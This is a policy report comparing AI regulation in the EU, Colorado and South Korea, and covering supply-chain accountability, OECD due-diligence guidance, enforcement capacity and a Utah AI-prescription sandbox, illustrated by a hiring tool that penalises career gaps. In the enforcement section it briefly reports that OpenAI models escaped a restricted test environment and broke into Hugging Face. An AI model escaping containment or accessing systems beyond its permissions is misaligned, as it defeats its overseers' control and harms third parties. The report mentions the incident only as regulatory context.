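AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, stresses in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the grace period for marking generated content doesn't extend to the other transparency duties. Lawmakers did not postpone the Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But those rules concern high-risk systems, and lawmakers did postpone the articles that classify systems as high-risk, so in practice these duties are delayed too.

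Many hiring tools may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble of the European Union's amendment, selling one copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model, so a vendor that sells a tool to a single employer in November 2027 can keep selling that model for years without the new duties. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the employer is exempt too. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in 2030.

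This exemption makes some sense for lifts, because a manufacturer can't easily redesign thousands of installed units, but less for software, which a vendor can change overnight. It may also discourage repairs, because rebuilding the model to stop it penalising career gaps could count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once. Software vendors update their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a year or two. Discrimination law and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

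The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by saying that strict duties didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

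This is a small loss for most office software. For the hiring tool, it leaves a gap until December 2027, when the people who oversee the tool will need to be competent to do so. Until then, the employer could send its recruiters a short video about AI and plausibly say it had supported their development.

### Colorado

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the requirements lawmakers dropped, including compulsory risk management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The remaining requirements are mainly about information.

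Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including hiring. For a hiring tool, the vendor must tell the employer the tool's purpose, its known harmful uses, the kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. The vendor must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and announce important updates. Both must keep records for at least three years.

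The employer must tell applicants in advance that it uses such a tool, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If it rejects the carer, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. She can then ask for more information, correct factual errors and request a "meaningful human review". If the tool misread the dates of her last job, she can have them corrected, but she has no right to correct the score itself.

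The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. In this case that means reading her application. Reviewing all 1,800 unread applications at three minutes each would take up the 90 hours the tool saved, and proper reviews would take longer. The employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and what that requires will depend largely on how the state's attorney general and the courts interpret it.

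The law imposes no general duty to test for bias. Because a vendor must disclose only the limitations it knows about, one that has never tested for career gaps has less to disclose. The liability rules partly make up for this, because a court could assign more of the fault to a vendor that avoided an obvious test. In a discrimination case under existing state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. If the vendor is 60% at fault and the damages are $50,000, its share is $30,000.

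The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A vendor whose manual says "do not use for automatic rejection" could therefore still be liable if its brochure promises to cut 2,000 applications to 200. The law voids any contract clause that passes on either company's liability for its own discriminatory acts. The exception is for a vendor that supplied the required information and whose customer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended.

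The Colorado statute's start date and detailed rules were still unsettled in late 2026. A lawsuit by xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page records a first draft of the rules on 11 August, and a revised draft followed on 6 October. The August draft went well beyond the statute, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). For example, it set out what employers must tell rejected applicants and who is qualified to review a decision.

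*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties under them take effect. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but it is right that companies can't plan around an undefined promise. Enforcement may be light anyway, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

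### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act itself puts most duties on one category, the "AI business operator". The science ministry's decree and guidelines divide operators into developers and "AI-using business operators", which provide products or services that use someone else's AI. For "high-impact" AI, which can include AI used in hiring, both must manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents.

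Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* shows how the guidelines divide this work by lifecycle stage. The developer looks for risks in the data and training, while the AI-using operator looks for them in the setting where the system is used. The developer builds an emergency stop, and the operator makes sure its staff can use it. The operator also has to collect complaints and pass them to the developer, who must work them into updates. The EU's rules lack this regular flow of information from customers.

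Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* confirms that an AI-using operator can rely on some of the developer's work if it hasn't substantially changed the system. According to Eichen, the operator can do this for risk management, explanations and user protection, but must still arrange its own human supervision and keep its own documents. Eichen also thinks the operator has to adapt the developer's measures to its own setting rather than just file them.

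The hiring case shows a problem with these categories. The law firm Shin & Kim points out that the act excludes "users", those who receive AI products or services. An employer that buys the tool for its own recruitment appears to be a user, so it has no duties under the act even though it chooses the cut-off. The vendor would be both developer and AI-using operator. It would have to notify its user, the employer, that the product contains AI, which the employer already knows. It would not have to notify the carer, who is not a user. A recruitment agency that ran the tool as a service for other companies would have an operator's duties.

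Penalties are low, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations.

| | EU | Colorado | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Law starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines mostly deferred |
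| Must the vendor look for bias? | Yes | No, but it must disclose known limitations | Indirectly, as a risk to fundamental rights |
| Must the employer provide competent oversight? | Yes | Only when a rejected applicant asks for a review | Apparently not, if it is only a user |
| What must the employer tell the carer? | That the tool helped to decide, and an explanation if she asks | That it uses the tool, and the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection | Apparently nothing under this act |

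Colorado's law is the most useful to the carer in the short term, because the employer must write to her even if she doesn't know that anything went wrong. The EU's rules would do more to prevent the problem, but only once they apply and only if the vendor's tool isn't exempt.

### Which principles became duties

The seven requirements that the European expert group set in 2019 did not all become law to the same extent. Most of the AI Act's duties can be traced to one of them.

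| Requirement | Duties that carry it | What is left without a binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design for oversight (provider); competent overseers (deployer) | Little |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy and security (provider); following instructions and suspending a risky system (deployer) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality (provider); relevant input data (deployer); the GDPR for both | Little |
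| Transparency | Documentation, instructions and logging (provider); informing workers and affected people (deployer) | Applicants' access to the technical documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examining data for bias and making the system accessible (provider); discrimination law for both | A limit on unequal results, and a part for stakeholders in the design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none for a hiring tool | Nearly everything |
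| Accountability | Quality system, declaration of conformity and incident reports (provider); logs and cooperation with regulators (deployer) | Compensation, which the Act leaves to other laws |

Robustness and accountability were easy to turn into legal requirements, since product safety law already had tests, records and declarations for them. Fairness became mainly a duty to look for bias. The Act requires the vendor to examine its data and take suitable measures, but it doesn't specify how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. Stakeholder participation, which the expert group wanted throughout a system's life, appears only among the aims of voluntary codes of conduct.

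Well-being has the weakest counterpart in the Act. The Act encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability, and developers of general-purpose models have to document energy use, but the vendor of a hiring tool has no duty to show that the tool benefits society. This is partly defensible, because a legal duty needs someone to perform it and a way to check that they have. Nobody could check whether one vendor had done enough for future generations, and some of these aims fit better in energy and labour laws.

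But some harms to society are specific, such as when many employers use the same tool and so turn away the same carers. The vendor's duty to manage risks to fundamental rights could cover this harm, but the Act doesn't mention it. A standard on risk management could require vendors to check how often their tools reject the same people across different customers.

### Can an employer oversee a tool it did not build?

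Both the EU's rules and Colorado's rely on people at the employer to catch the tool's mistakes. Those people may trust the tool's output too much, a tendency the AI Act calls "automation bias". Recruiters also can't inspect the model, and AstraZeneca's experience suggests that even a large company may fail to get a supplier's training data.

A more basic obstacle is that recruiters see only the applications that the tool ranks highly. Suppose five recruiters each read 40 of the top 200 applications, and six of those 200 are from carers. Each recruiter sees about one carer, when an even-handed tool would have shown them about five. No single application looks wrong, and even alert recruiters can't overrule the tool's ranking of people they never see.

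The recruiters may also agree with the mistake, since the tool copies the decisions of recruiters like them. If an employer's staff rarely disagree with the ranking, that is very weak evidence that the ranking is sound. At least one of the overseers should come from outside recruitment.

Despite these difficulties, the employer can still oversee the tool, because it can check results without understanding the model. Reading 100 applications chosen at random from the 1,800 below the cut-off would take five hours. If one in twenty of the 1,800 applicants deserved an interview, the sample would probably contain about five of them, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. If its contract allows, the employer could also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career gap. Either check would give the employer grounds to suspend the tool and demand an answer from the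 vendor, though neither would reveal why the tool ranks carers lower.

Small employers have a harder time telling whether a screening tool penalizes career gaps. Say a firm gets 50 applications, six of them from people with career gaps, and reads the five that the tool ranks highest. Even if the tool ignored gaps completely, none of the six would be in the top five about half the time. The firm could track its own results for years and learn almost nothing, while the vendor could combine the figures from 300 such firms and see any pattern within months. For small deployers, the vendor should therefore do the statistical monitoring, and the firm's own oversight should concentrate on individual decisions that look odd.

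Another problem is that under some laws, human involvement determines whether the rules apply at all. California's regulations on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Similarly, according to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact under the Korean guidelines if someone with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision.

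As written, both tests exclude rubber-stamping, and neither should help the employer with the 1,800 applications that nobody reads. But they give companies a reason to overstate their oversight, and a regulator would have to watch recruiters at work to know whether a company's description was true. The EU's approach is safer because a recruiter's review of the ranking does not release the vendor from its duty to examine the data for bias.

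## Who is responsible when a system is built from other companies' parts?

A vendor can examine training data for bias only if it has the data. Suppose it rebuilds the hiring tool on a general-purpose language model from another company, the model developer, and rents access to the model through a cloud company. The vendor writes the instructions for ranking applications but has never seen the text the model learned from. The employer then adapts the tool by entering its own preferences on a settings page. The tool again ranks the carer 900th, and this time the model developer, the cloud company, the vendor and the employer all had a part in the result.

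When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the problem of "many hands". Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems are prone to it, because groups write software and often include components that others made. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that cloud services have made the problem harder. A company that once built a component into its product now often rents a service, which the supplier runs and can change at any time. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that belong to others.

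### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. Faults can easily spread across this horizon. If a facial recognition service works badly for some groups, every product that uses it inherits the bias, and the companies selling those products may notice only when something odd happens.

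Instructions to language models are a good example. Each company in a chain can add its own, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only what it added. Suppose the vendor tells the model to favour recent experience, and the employer tells it to prefer people who need little training. Neither instruction mentions career gaps. An even-handed tool would again put about 24 applicants with a career gap in the top 200.

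| Instructions in use | Applicants with a career gap in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24 |
| The vendor's only | 21 |
| The employer's only | 20 |
| Both | 6 |

Before selling the tool, the vendor tests its own instruction and sees a drop of three, which could be chance. The serious harm appears only when the employer adds its preference. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons the company at the end of a chain may not know about a risk. The other two are that a supplier keeps the risk confidential or doesn't know it created one.

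We can't divide the blame by how much each company contributed, because the contributions don't add up to the total. Applicants with gaps lose 18 places when both instructions are present. The vendor's instruction alone lowers them three places and the employer's alone lowers them four, so the other 11 are lost only when the two are combined. Measuring how many places applicants would regain if one company deleted its instruction doesn't solve the problem, since the result is 14 for the vendor and 15 for the employer, a total of 29 when only 18 were lost.

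It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that responsibility should also depend on what each party knew, controlled and could prevent. Here either company could have fixed most of the problem by deleting one sentence. The employer couldn't see the vendor's instruction, but it could have found the problem by running the tool with and without its own preference. The vendor could have tested the tool with the kinds of preference customers are likely to type. Both companies can be asked why they didn't run a simple test, so *No One to Blame* (2026) is too pessimistic for this case when it includes supply chains among the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for AI.

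### Engineers who look elsewhere in the chain

Whether anyone runs the test depends on whether they think it is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Responsible AI guidelines ask engineers to consider how their systems might do harm, but many of those interviewed thought such questions were beyond their power or ability to answer, or were somebody else's responsibility.

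When a shop chooses staff using a vendor's software built on another company's model, an engineer at the model developer doesn't know about that use, and an engineer at the vendor can't find out how the model developer collected its data. But a company can also choose not to find out. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that Nike at first disclaimed responsibility for sweatshops because subcontractors ran them, and says OpenAI did the same over the poorly paid workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT. Both companies had chosen their subcontractors and could have asked about conditions.

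Twenty-seven interviews show that the attitude exists, but not how common it is or whether it makes products worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes research on which organisations supply which as relatively underdeveloped.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act deals with many contributors mainly by making one company, the provider, answerable for each high-risk system. For the hiring tool, the provider is the vendor, even if another company made the model inside it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of that provision of the Act as amended in July 2026, lists three situations in which the provider's role passes to someone else. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

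| Trigger | In the hiring case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A recruitment agency resells the tool under its own brand | The agency becomes the provider, though its contract with the vendor may allocate the duties differently |
| Substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk | The employer retrains the tool on its own past hires, which the vendor never planned for | The employer becomes the provider of its version, and the vendor remains the provider of everyone else's |
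| Changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk | The employer drops the vendor and has a general office chatbot rank the applications | The employer becomes the provider of a hiring system |

A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The employer's sentence about training probably doesn't count, because the vendor built the settings page for such preferences. The employer would therefore remain a deployer, even though its sentence caused most of the harm. The vendor would remain responsible for the result, so it has a good reason to limit what customers can type.

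Changing a system's purpose is the easiest way to become its provider by accident. A personnel manager who pastes 2,000 applications into a chatbot may not realise that the employer must now carry out a conformity assessment, prepare technical documentation and meet all the other obligations of a provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, also concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably make the deployer its provider.

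The original provider normally has to help the new provider. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily put such a statement in its terms of use, which would leave the employer with all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

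This is defensible as a way to steer employers towards products designed for hiring, but it protects the carer only if the manager reads the terms or a regulator finds out.

Data protection law relies less on a single responsible company. Cobbe and colleagues describe rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that several parties can be "controllers" of the same chain of data processing. A party that influences the processing can be a controller even if it never has access to the data, but it usually isn't responsible for stages it doesn't influence. This approach fits the two instructions better than the AI Act does, because both companies shaped the ranking. The drawback is that nobody may know who the controllers are until a court has decided.

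### What the model developer must tell the vendor

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required model developers to give companies that intend to build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to comply with the Act themselves. This duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Developers that release a model's parameters and other details under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model has "systemic risk".

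*Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its developer allows, its size and design, and the type and origin of its training data. The vendor might learn that the model was trained on web pages and books, but not whether those texts tend to portray carers as less committed to work.

The list also doesn't include test results, which developers have to record in a separate file that regulators can request. Even a full set of results probably wouldn't cover ranking applicants for customer-service jobs, although the vendor could argue that it can't understand the model's limits without them. The vendor has to run its own tests for that task, and it can do so without seeing any training data.

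Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads a free general-purpose model for a high-risk system would therefore seem to need a written agreement with the model's developer, which may not respond to a request for one.

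Schnurr identifies a similar difficulty with paid models. The wording suggests a separate agreement with each supplier, but the vendor may have a contract only with the cloud company. Schnurr therefore recommends that each company get the information it needs from its own supplier. This is more practical, but information can get lost along the chain. If the model developer and the cloud company each pass on four out of five relevant warnings, only 64% of the developer's warnings reach the vendor.

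Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify, but this reading would also spare large suppliers a lot of work, and Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If regulators adopt this reading, they should require the cloud company to get answers from the model developer, because otherwise the vendor's questions won't get past the cloud company.

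### What contracts can add

A contract can cover what the law leaves vague. The companies in the hiring case might agree that:

- the vendor tells the employer whose models and data the tool relies on, and gives notice before replacing any of them
- the model developer gives 60 days' notice before changing or withdrawing a version, so that the vendor can repeat its test on career gaps
- the cloud company keeps records of the tool's requests to the model and releases them if an applicant complains
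- any supplier that hears of a serious fault from one customer warns the others

The records matter because, as Schnurr notes, a company that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. Without those logs, the vendor may be unable to tell which version of the model ranked the carer. The employer's contract should also require the vendor to get matching promises from its own suppliers.

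The vendor may not succeed. If it spends €200,000 a year with a model developer that earns €20 billion, it accounts for 0.001% of the developer's revenue. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the company that depends less on the other has more power in these chains. A large supplier depends little on any one customer, whose product may not work without the supplier. Smaller customers generally get a standard contract, whose terms the supplier may later change.

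The vendor can gain some leverage by designing its tool to run on models from two developers. It would have to test everything twice, but it could credibly threaten to switch. It could also negotiate jointly with other vendors, within the limits of competition law. Ordinary bargaining is more likely to work between the employer and the vendor, because an employer can buy a different hiring tool or go back to having recruiters read the applications. The legal duty to share information therefore matters most between the vendor and the model developer, where contracts are weakest.

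### The OECD's guidance for the whole chain

The AI Act says little about companies further up the chain, such as those that label data or finance AI. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, covers them too. "Due diligence" here means looking for harm that a company's own activities or its business partners may cause, and dealing with it. According to *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, all OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU back the document. It is voluntary and applies to AI the OECD's older guidelines for multinational companies, which have six steps:

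1. Make responsible conduct part of the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell others what the company found and did.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

All companies should follow all six steps, but the practical examples for finding and reducing harm differ between three groups.

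| Group | In the hiring case | To find harm | To reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of inputs | The cloud company, data labellers and investors | Learn which business partners develop AI and what kinds, and question those whose systems carry high risks | Put conditions in contracts and use their influence |
| Developers and operators | The model developer and the vendor | Keep a register of systems, consider foreseeable misuse, consult affected people and flag risky sales | Check data, explain outputs, monitor the system after release, and withdraw it if the harm is severe |
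| Users | The employer | List every use of AI in the company and ask developers what risks they found | Involve workers' representatives, test outputs where feasible and consider disclosing the use of AI |

An EU "deployer" is closest to a "user" in this scheme, because the OECD uses "deploy" for making a system available. A company can belong to more than one group. An employer that modifies a model for its own purposes might also count as a developer.

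What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it *causes* the harm, it should stop and remedy it. If it *contributes* substantially, it should end its contribution, remedy its part and press the others to act. If it is only *directly linked* through a business partner, it should use its influence on that partner. In one of the OECD's examples, a company buys labelled medical images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from the work. The buyer is directly linked to the harm, but it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

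In the hiring case, the employer and the vendor would probably both be contributing to the harm, since their instructions together caused it. The model developer might only be linked to the harm until the vendor reports the problem and the developer ignores it. Under the guidance, companies should not shift their responsibility to others. Two companies can each have a full duty to prevent the same harm, so there is no need to divide the 18 lost places between them, although compensation still has to be divided.

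The guidance is less helpful to a company whose supplier won't cooperate. The OECD acknowledges that some stages of AI development have so few suppliers that leaving one may be impossible. In that case, it recommends that the company report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier, reconsider whether to stay if circumstances change, and perhaps explain publicly why it is staying. The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies that many others depend on, such as developers of large models. If one of these does proper due diligence, its customers have less to check, although they still have to trust it.

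### What the critics wanted

OECD Watch, which represents campaign groups at the OECD, calls the guidance useful but disappointing. Its main complaint is that the guidance doesn't list the many kinds of harm AI can do, with examples. It also objects that the guidance doesn't single out governments as users and possible misusers of AI, and only implies that other standards are weak on consulting people and on remedies. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports similar criticism from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, which wanted concrete recommendations on labour rights.

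The OECD says it didn't list harms because it chose a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", meaning that a list would go out of date. The guidance does list a few high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, but it doesn't explain what tends to go wrong with them. A vendor of such software could follow all six steps in good faith and never consider how it treats career gaps. The OECD could have kept the main text general and put examples in an annex that it updates. It planned something similar, an online tool with use cases, which was expected in the middle of the year according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

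The other two complaints are only partly fair. The guidance lists law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the users whose identity affects the risk, and it warns companies against letting AI help to repress peaceful protest. It also says that other frameworks cover consultation and remedies less fully, though it doesn't say which ones.

### Systems that choose their own suppliers

Suppose the vendor turns its tool into an agent, a system that decides which steps to take. To assess an applicant, it might search the web, look up a former employer or send a writing sample to a testing service. The chain of suppliers is now different for each applicant. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that a chain's full structure may become clear only after it has produced its result. Agents make this much more common.

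Schnurr points out that an AI agent's connection to an outside service is made only while the agent is running, so the service's provider may never learn that the service is part of a high-risk system. Written agreements are hardly possible in these conditions, and it is unclear whether the EU AI Act's duty to make one applies to such services. Many of the services are free to use, but few have the open-source licence that would exempt them.

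Testing is also harder, because an agent that can choose among ten services and calls three different ones in some order has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible chains. The OECD warns that two AI systems, each harmless alone, can do harm when they interact without safeguards. For example, a testing service that marks down old-fashioned phrasing and an agent that favours recent experience might be tolerable separately, but together they could push the carer much further down.

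The vendor can avoid most of this by limiting the agent to three services, all under contract, and recording every call. The agent can then call all three in only six different orders, and the vendor can test each one. The agent would find less information, but a recruiter can look up a missing fact. If the vendor lets the agent use any service it finds, the vendor should be responsible for what the agent finds and uses, because a search engine's operator can't know that somebody's job application depends on the results.

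## What can regulators, civil society and affected people do?

Companies in a supply chain have more reason to take their duties seriously if someone outside the chain can hold them to account. In the hiring case, that could be a regulator, a campaign group, a trade union or the carer ranked 900th. Regulators have the strongest powers, but in late 2026 some EU countries had not yet appointed theirs.

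### Five tasks for a regulator

The EU AI Act divides the work of regulation among several bodies:

| Task | Who does it | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | The European Parliament and national governments pass the law, and the Commission can amend some details | They made hiring a high-risk use |
| Give guidance | Mainly the Commission, which includes the AI Office | The AI Office drafts the form a city council will use to assess effects on applicants' rights |
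| Supervise trials | Mainly national authorities | The vendor tries out a new version while officials watch |
| Investigate | National market surveillance authorities for most AI systems, the AI Office for general-purpose models | An inspector demands the vendor's tests on career gaps |
| Punish | Mostly the same bodies | The authority fines the vendor or orders it to withdraw the tool |

These tasks can conflict. An official who has spent six months helping a vendor through a trial may be reluctant to fine it later, so an authority should give the two jobs to different people.

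Market surveillance authorities can monitor systems remotely and access a provider's documentation, datasets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. An inspector could therefore see the training data that the employer and its auditor couldn't get. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act if they need them for their own work. An equality body looking into the carer's case could read the vendor's bias tests.

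The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of supervising some AI systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. A developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model would answer to the AI Office, while a vendor that built one on a rented model would answer to a national authority.

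The office has few people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That month, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The *New York Times* reported that the case was hard to fit under the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

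### Which EU countries have appointed their authorities?

EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had a contact point for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By 17 June nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and the authority that oversees testing bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act. Another twelve, including Germany and France, had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. The other six had appointed neither. The Commission's list still had gaps in September, though all 27 had by then named their fundamental rights bodies.

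Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counts 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, while the law firm CMS puts the number in the EU at around 2,000 (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). The gap probably depends on whether one counts every local and specialised office. Cyprus has given all market surveillance under the Act to its communications commissioner, while Ireland has divided it among 15 existing bodies. Specialised bodies know their own industries, which helps with medical devices, but employers in every industry use hiring tools, so a vendor of those tools could get different answers from different offices.

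The delay does limited damage for hiring tools, because most of the duties that cover them don't start until December 2027. But the ban on reading applicants' emotions from their faces already applies, and it is unclear who would enforce it in a country with no authority in place.

### Consumer law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

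In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) first reported the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models.

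The request for marketing material matters because the FTC can act against deceptive claims without any law on AI. If the vendor promises "bias-free hiring" in its brochure and its own tests show that carers rank lower, the FTC could call the brochure deceptive. A vendor that promises nothing is harder to catch, because the agency would have to argue that the tool is unfair. It did so in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for five years. Rite Aid had bought the software from outside vendors, so deployers can be at risk as well as developers.

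The FTC can act now because the law it enforces is general, whereas the EU's detailed duties for hiring tools haven't taken effect yet. But a general law doesn't list tests for the vendor to run before release. The FTC also normally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, only for violating a later order. How far the agency pursues AI companies depends on who runs it.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

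In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tries a product on real customers while a regulator supervises, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's AI office can negotiate an exception to the rules, but the agency that regulates the industry must agree to it, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state can remove a company that breaks the terms, and taking part doesn't count as state approval of the product, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*.

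In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to let an AI prescribe acne treatments (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by physicians. If the physicians find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still plausibly be as high as the figure in the last column below (at the 95% confidence level).

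| Patients | What a physician does | Dangerous mistakes could still be as common as |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A clean record with 100 patients is therefore weak evidence of safety. It can justify the second stage only if physicians review each decision quickly enough to reach a patient before a wrong treatment does much harm. Acne treatments also often take weeks to work, so if the first 100 patients sign up within a few days, the company could reach the second stage before anyone knows how the treatment affected them. A minimum length for the first stage, such as three months, would prevent this.

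The move to weekly samples needs stronger evidence. With 10,000 patients a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 dangerous mistakes. That might be tolerable if the worst outcome were a rash, but not if the AI prescribed a treatment that is unsafe in pregnancy. The overall rate can also be low even when the rate in a small group is high. If the AI judges photographs and only 25 of the 500 patients have dark skin, its error rate for patients with dark skin could still be 11% even if it made no errors on those 25. The state should ask for separate results for each group and keep full review for any group that is too small.

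Weekly samples then have to catch any new problems. Suppose a software update makes 1% of prescriptions dangerous. A random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one each week, and even after ten weeks the chance is 87%. Physicians should therefore go back to checking every prescription after a major update or a serious mistake. Someone other than the company should draw the sample.

In another Utah pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that physicians would disagree with 2% of the time would have a 44% chance of passing the first test, but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. Pass marks like these are better than patient numbers alone, provided that physicians make their own decision before they see the AI's. Otherwise, they may sometimes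 agree out of deference to the AI.

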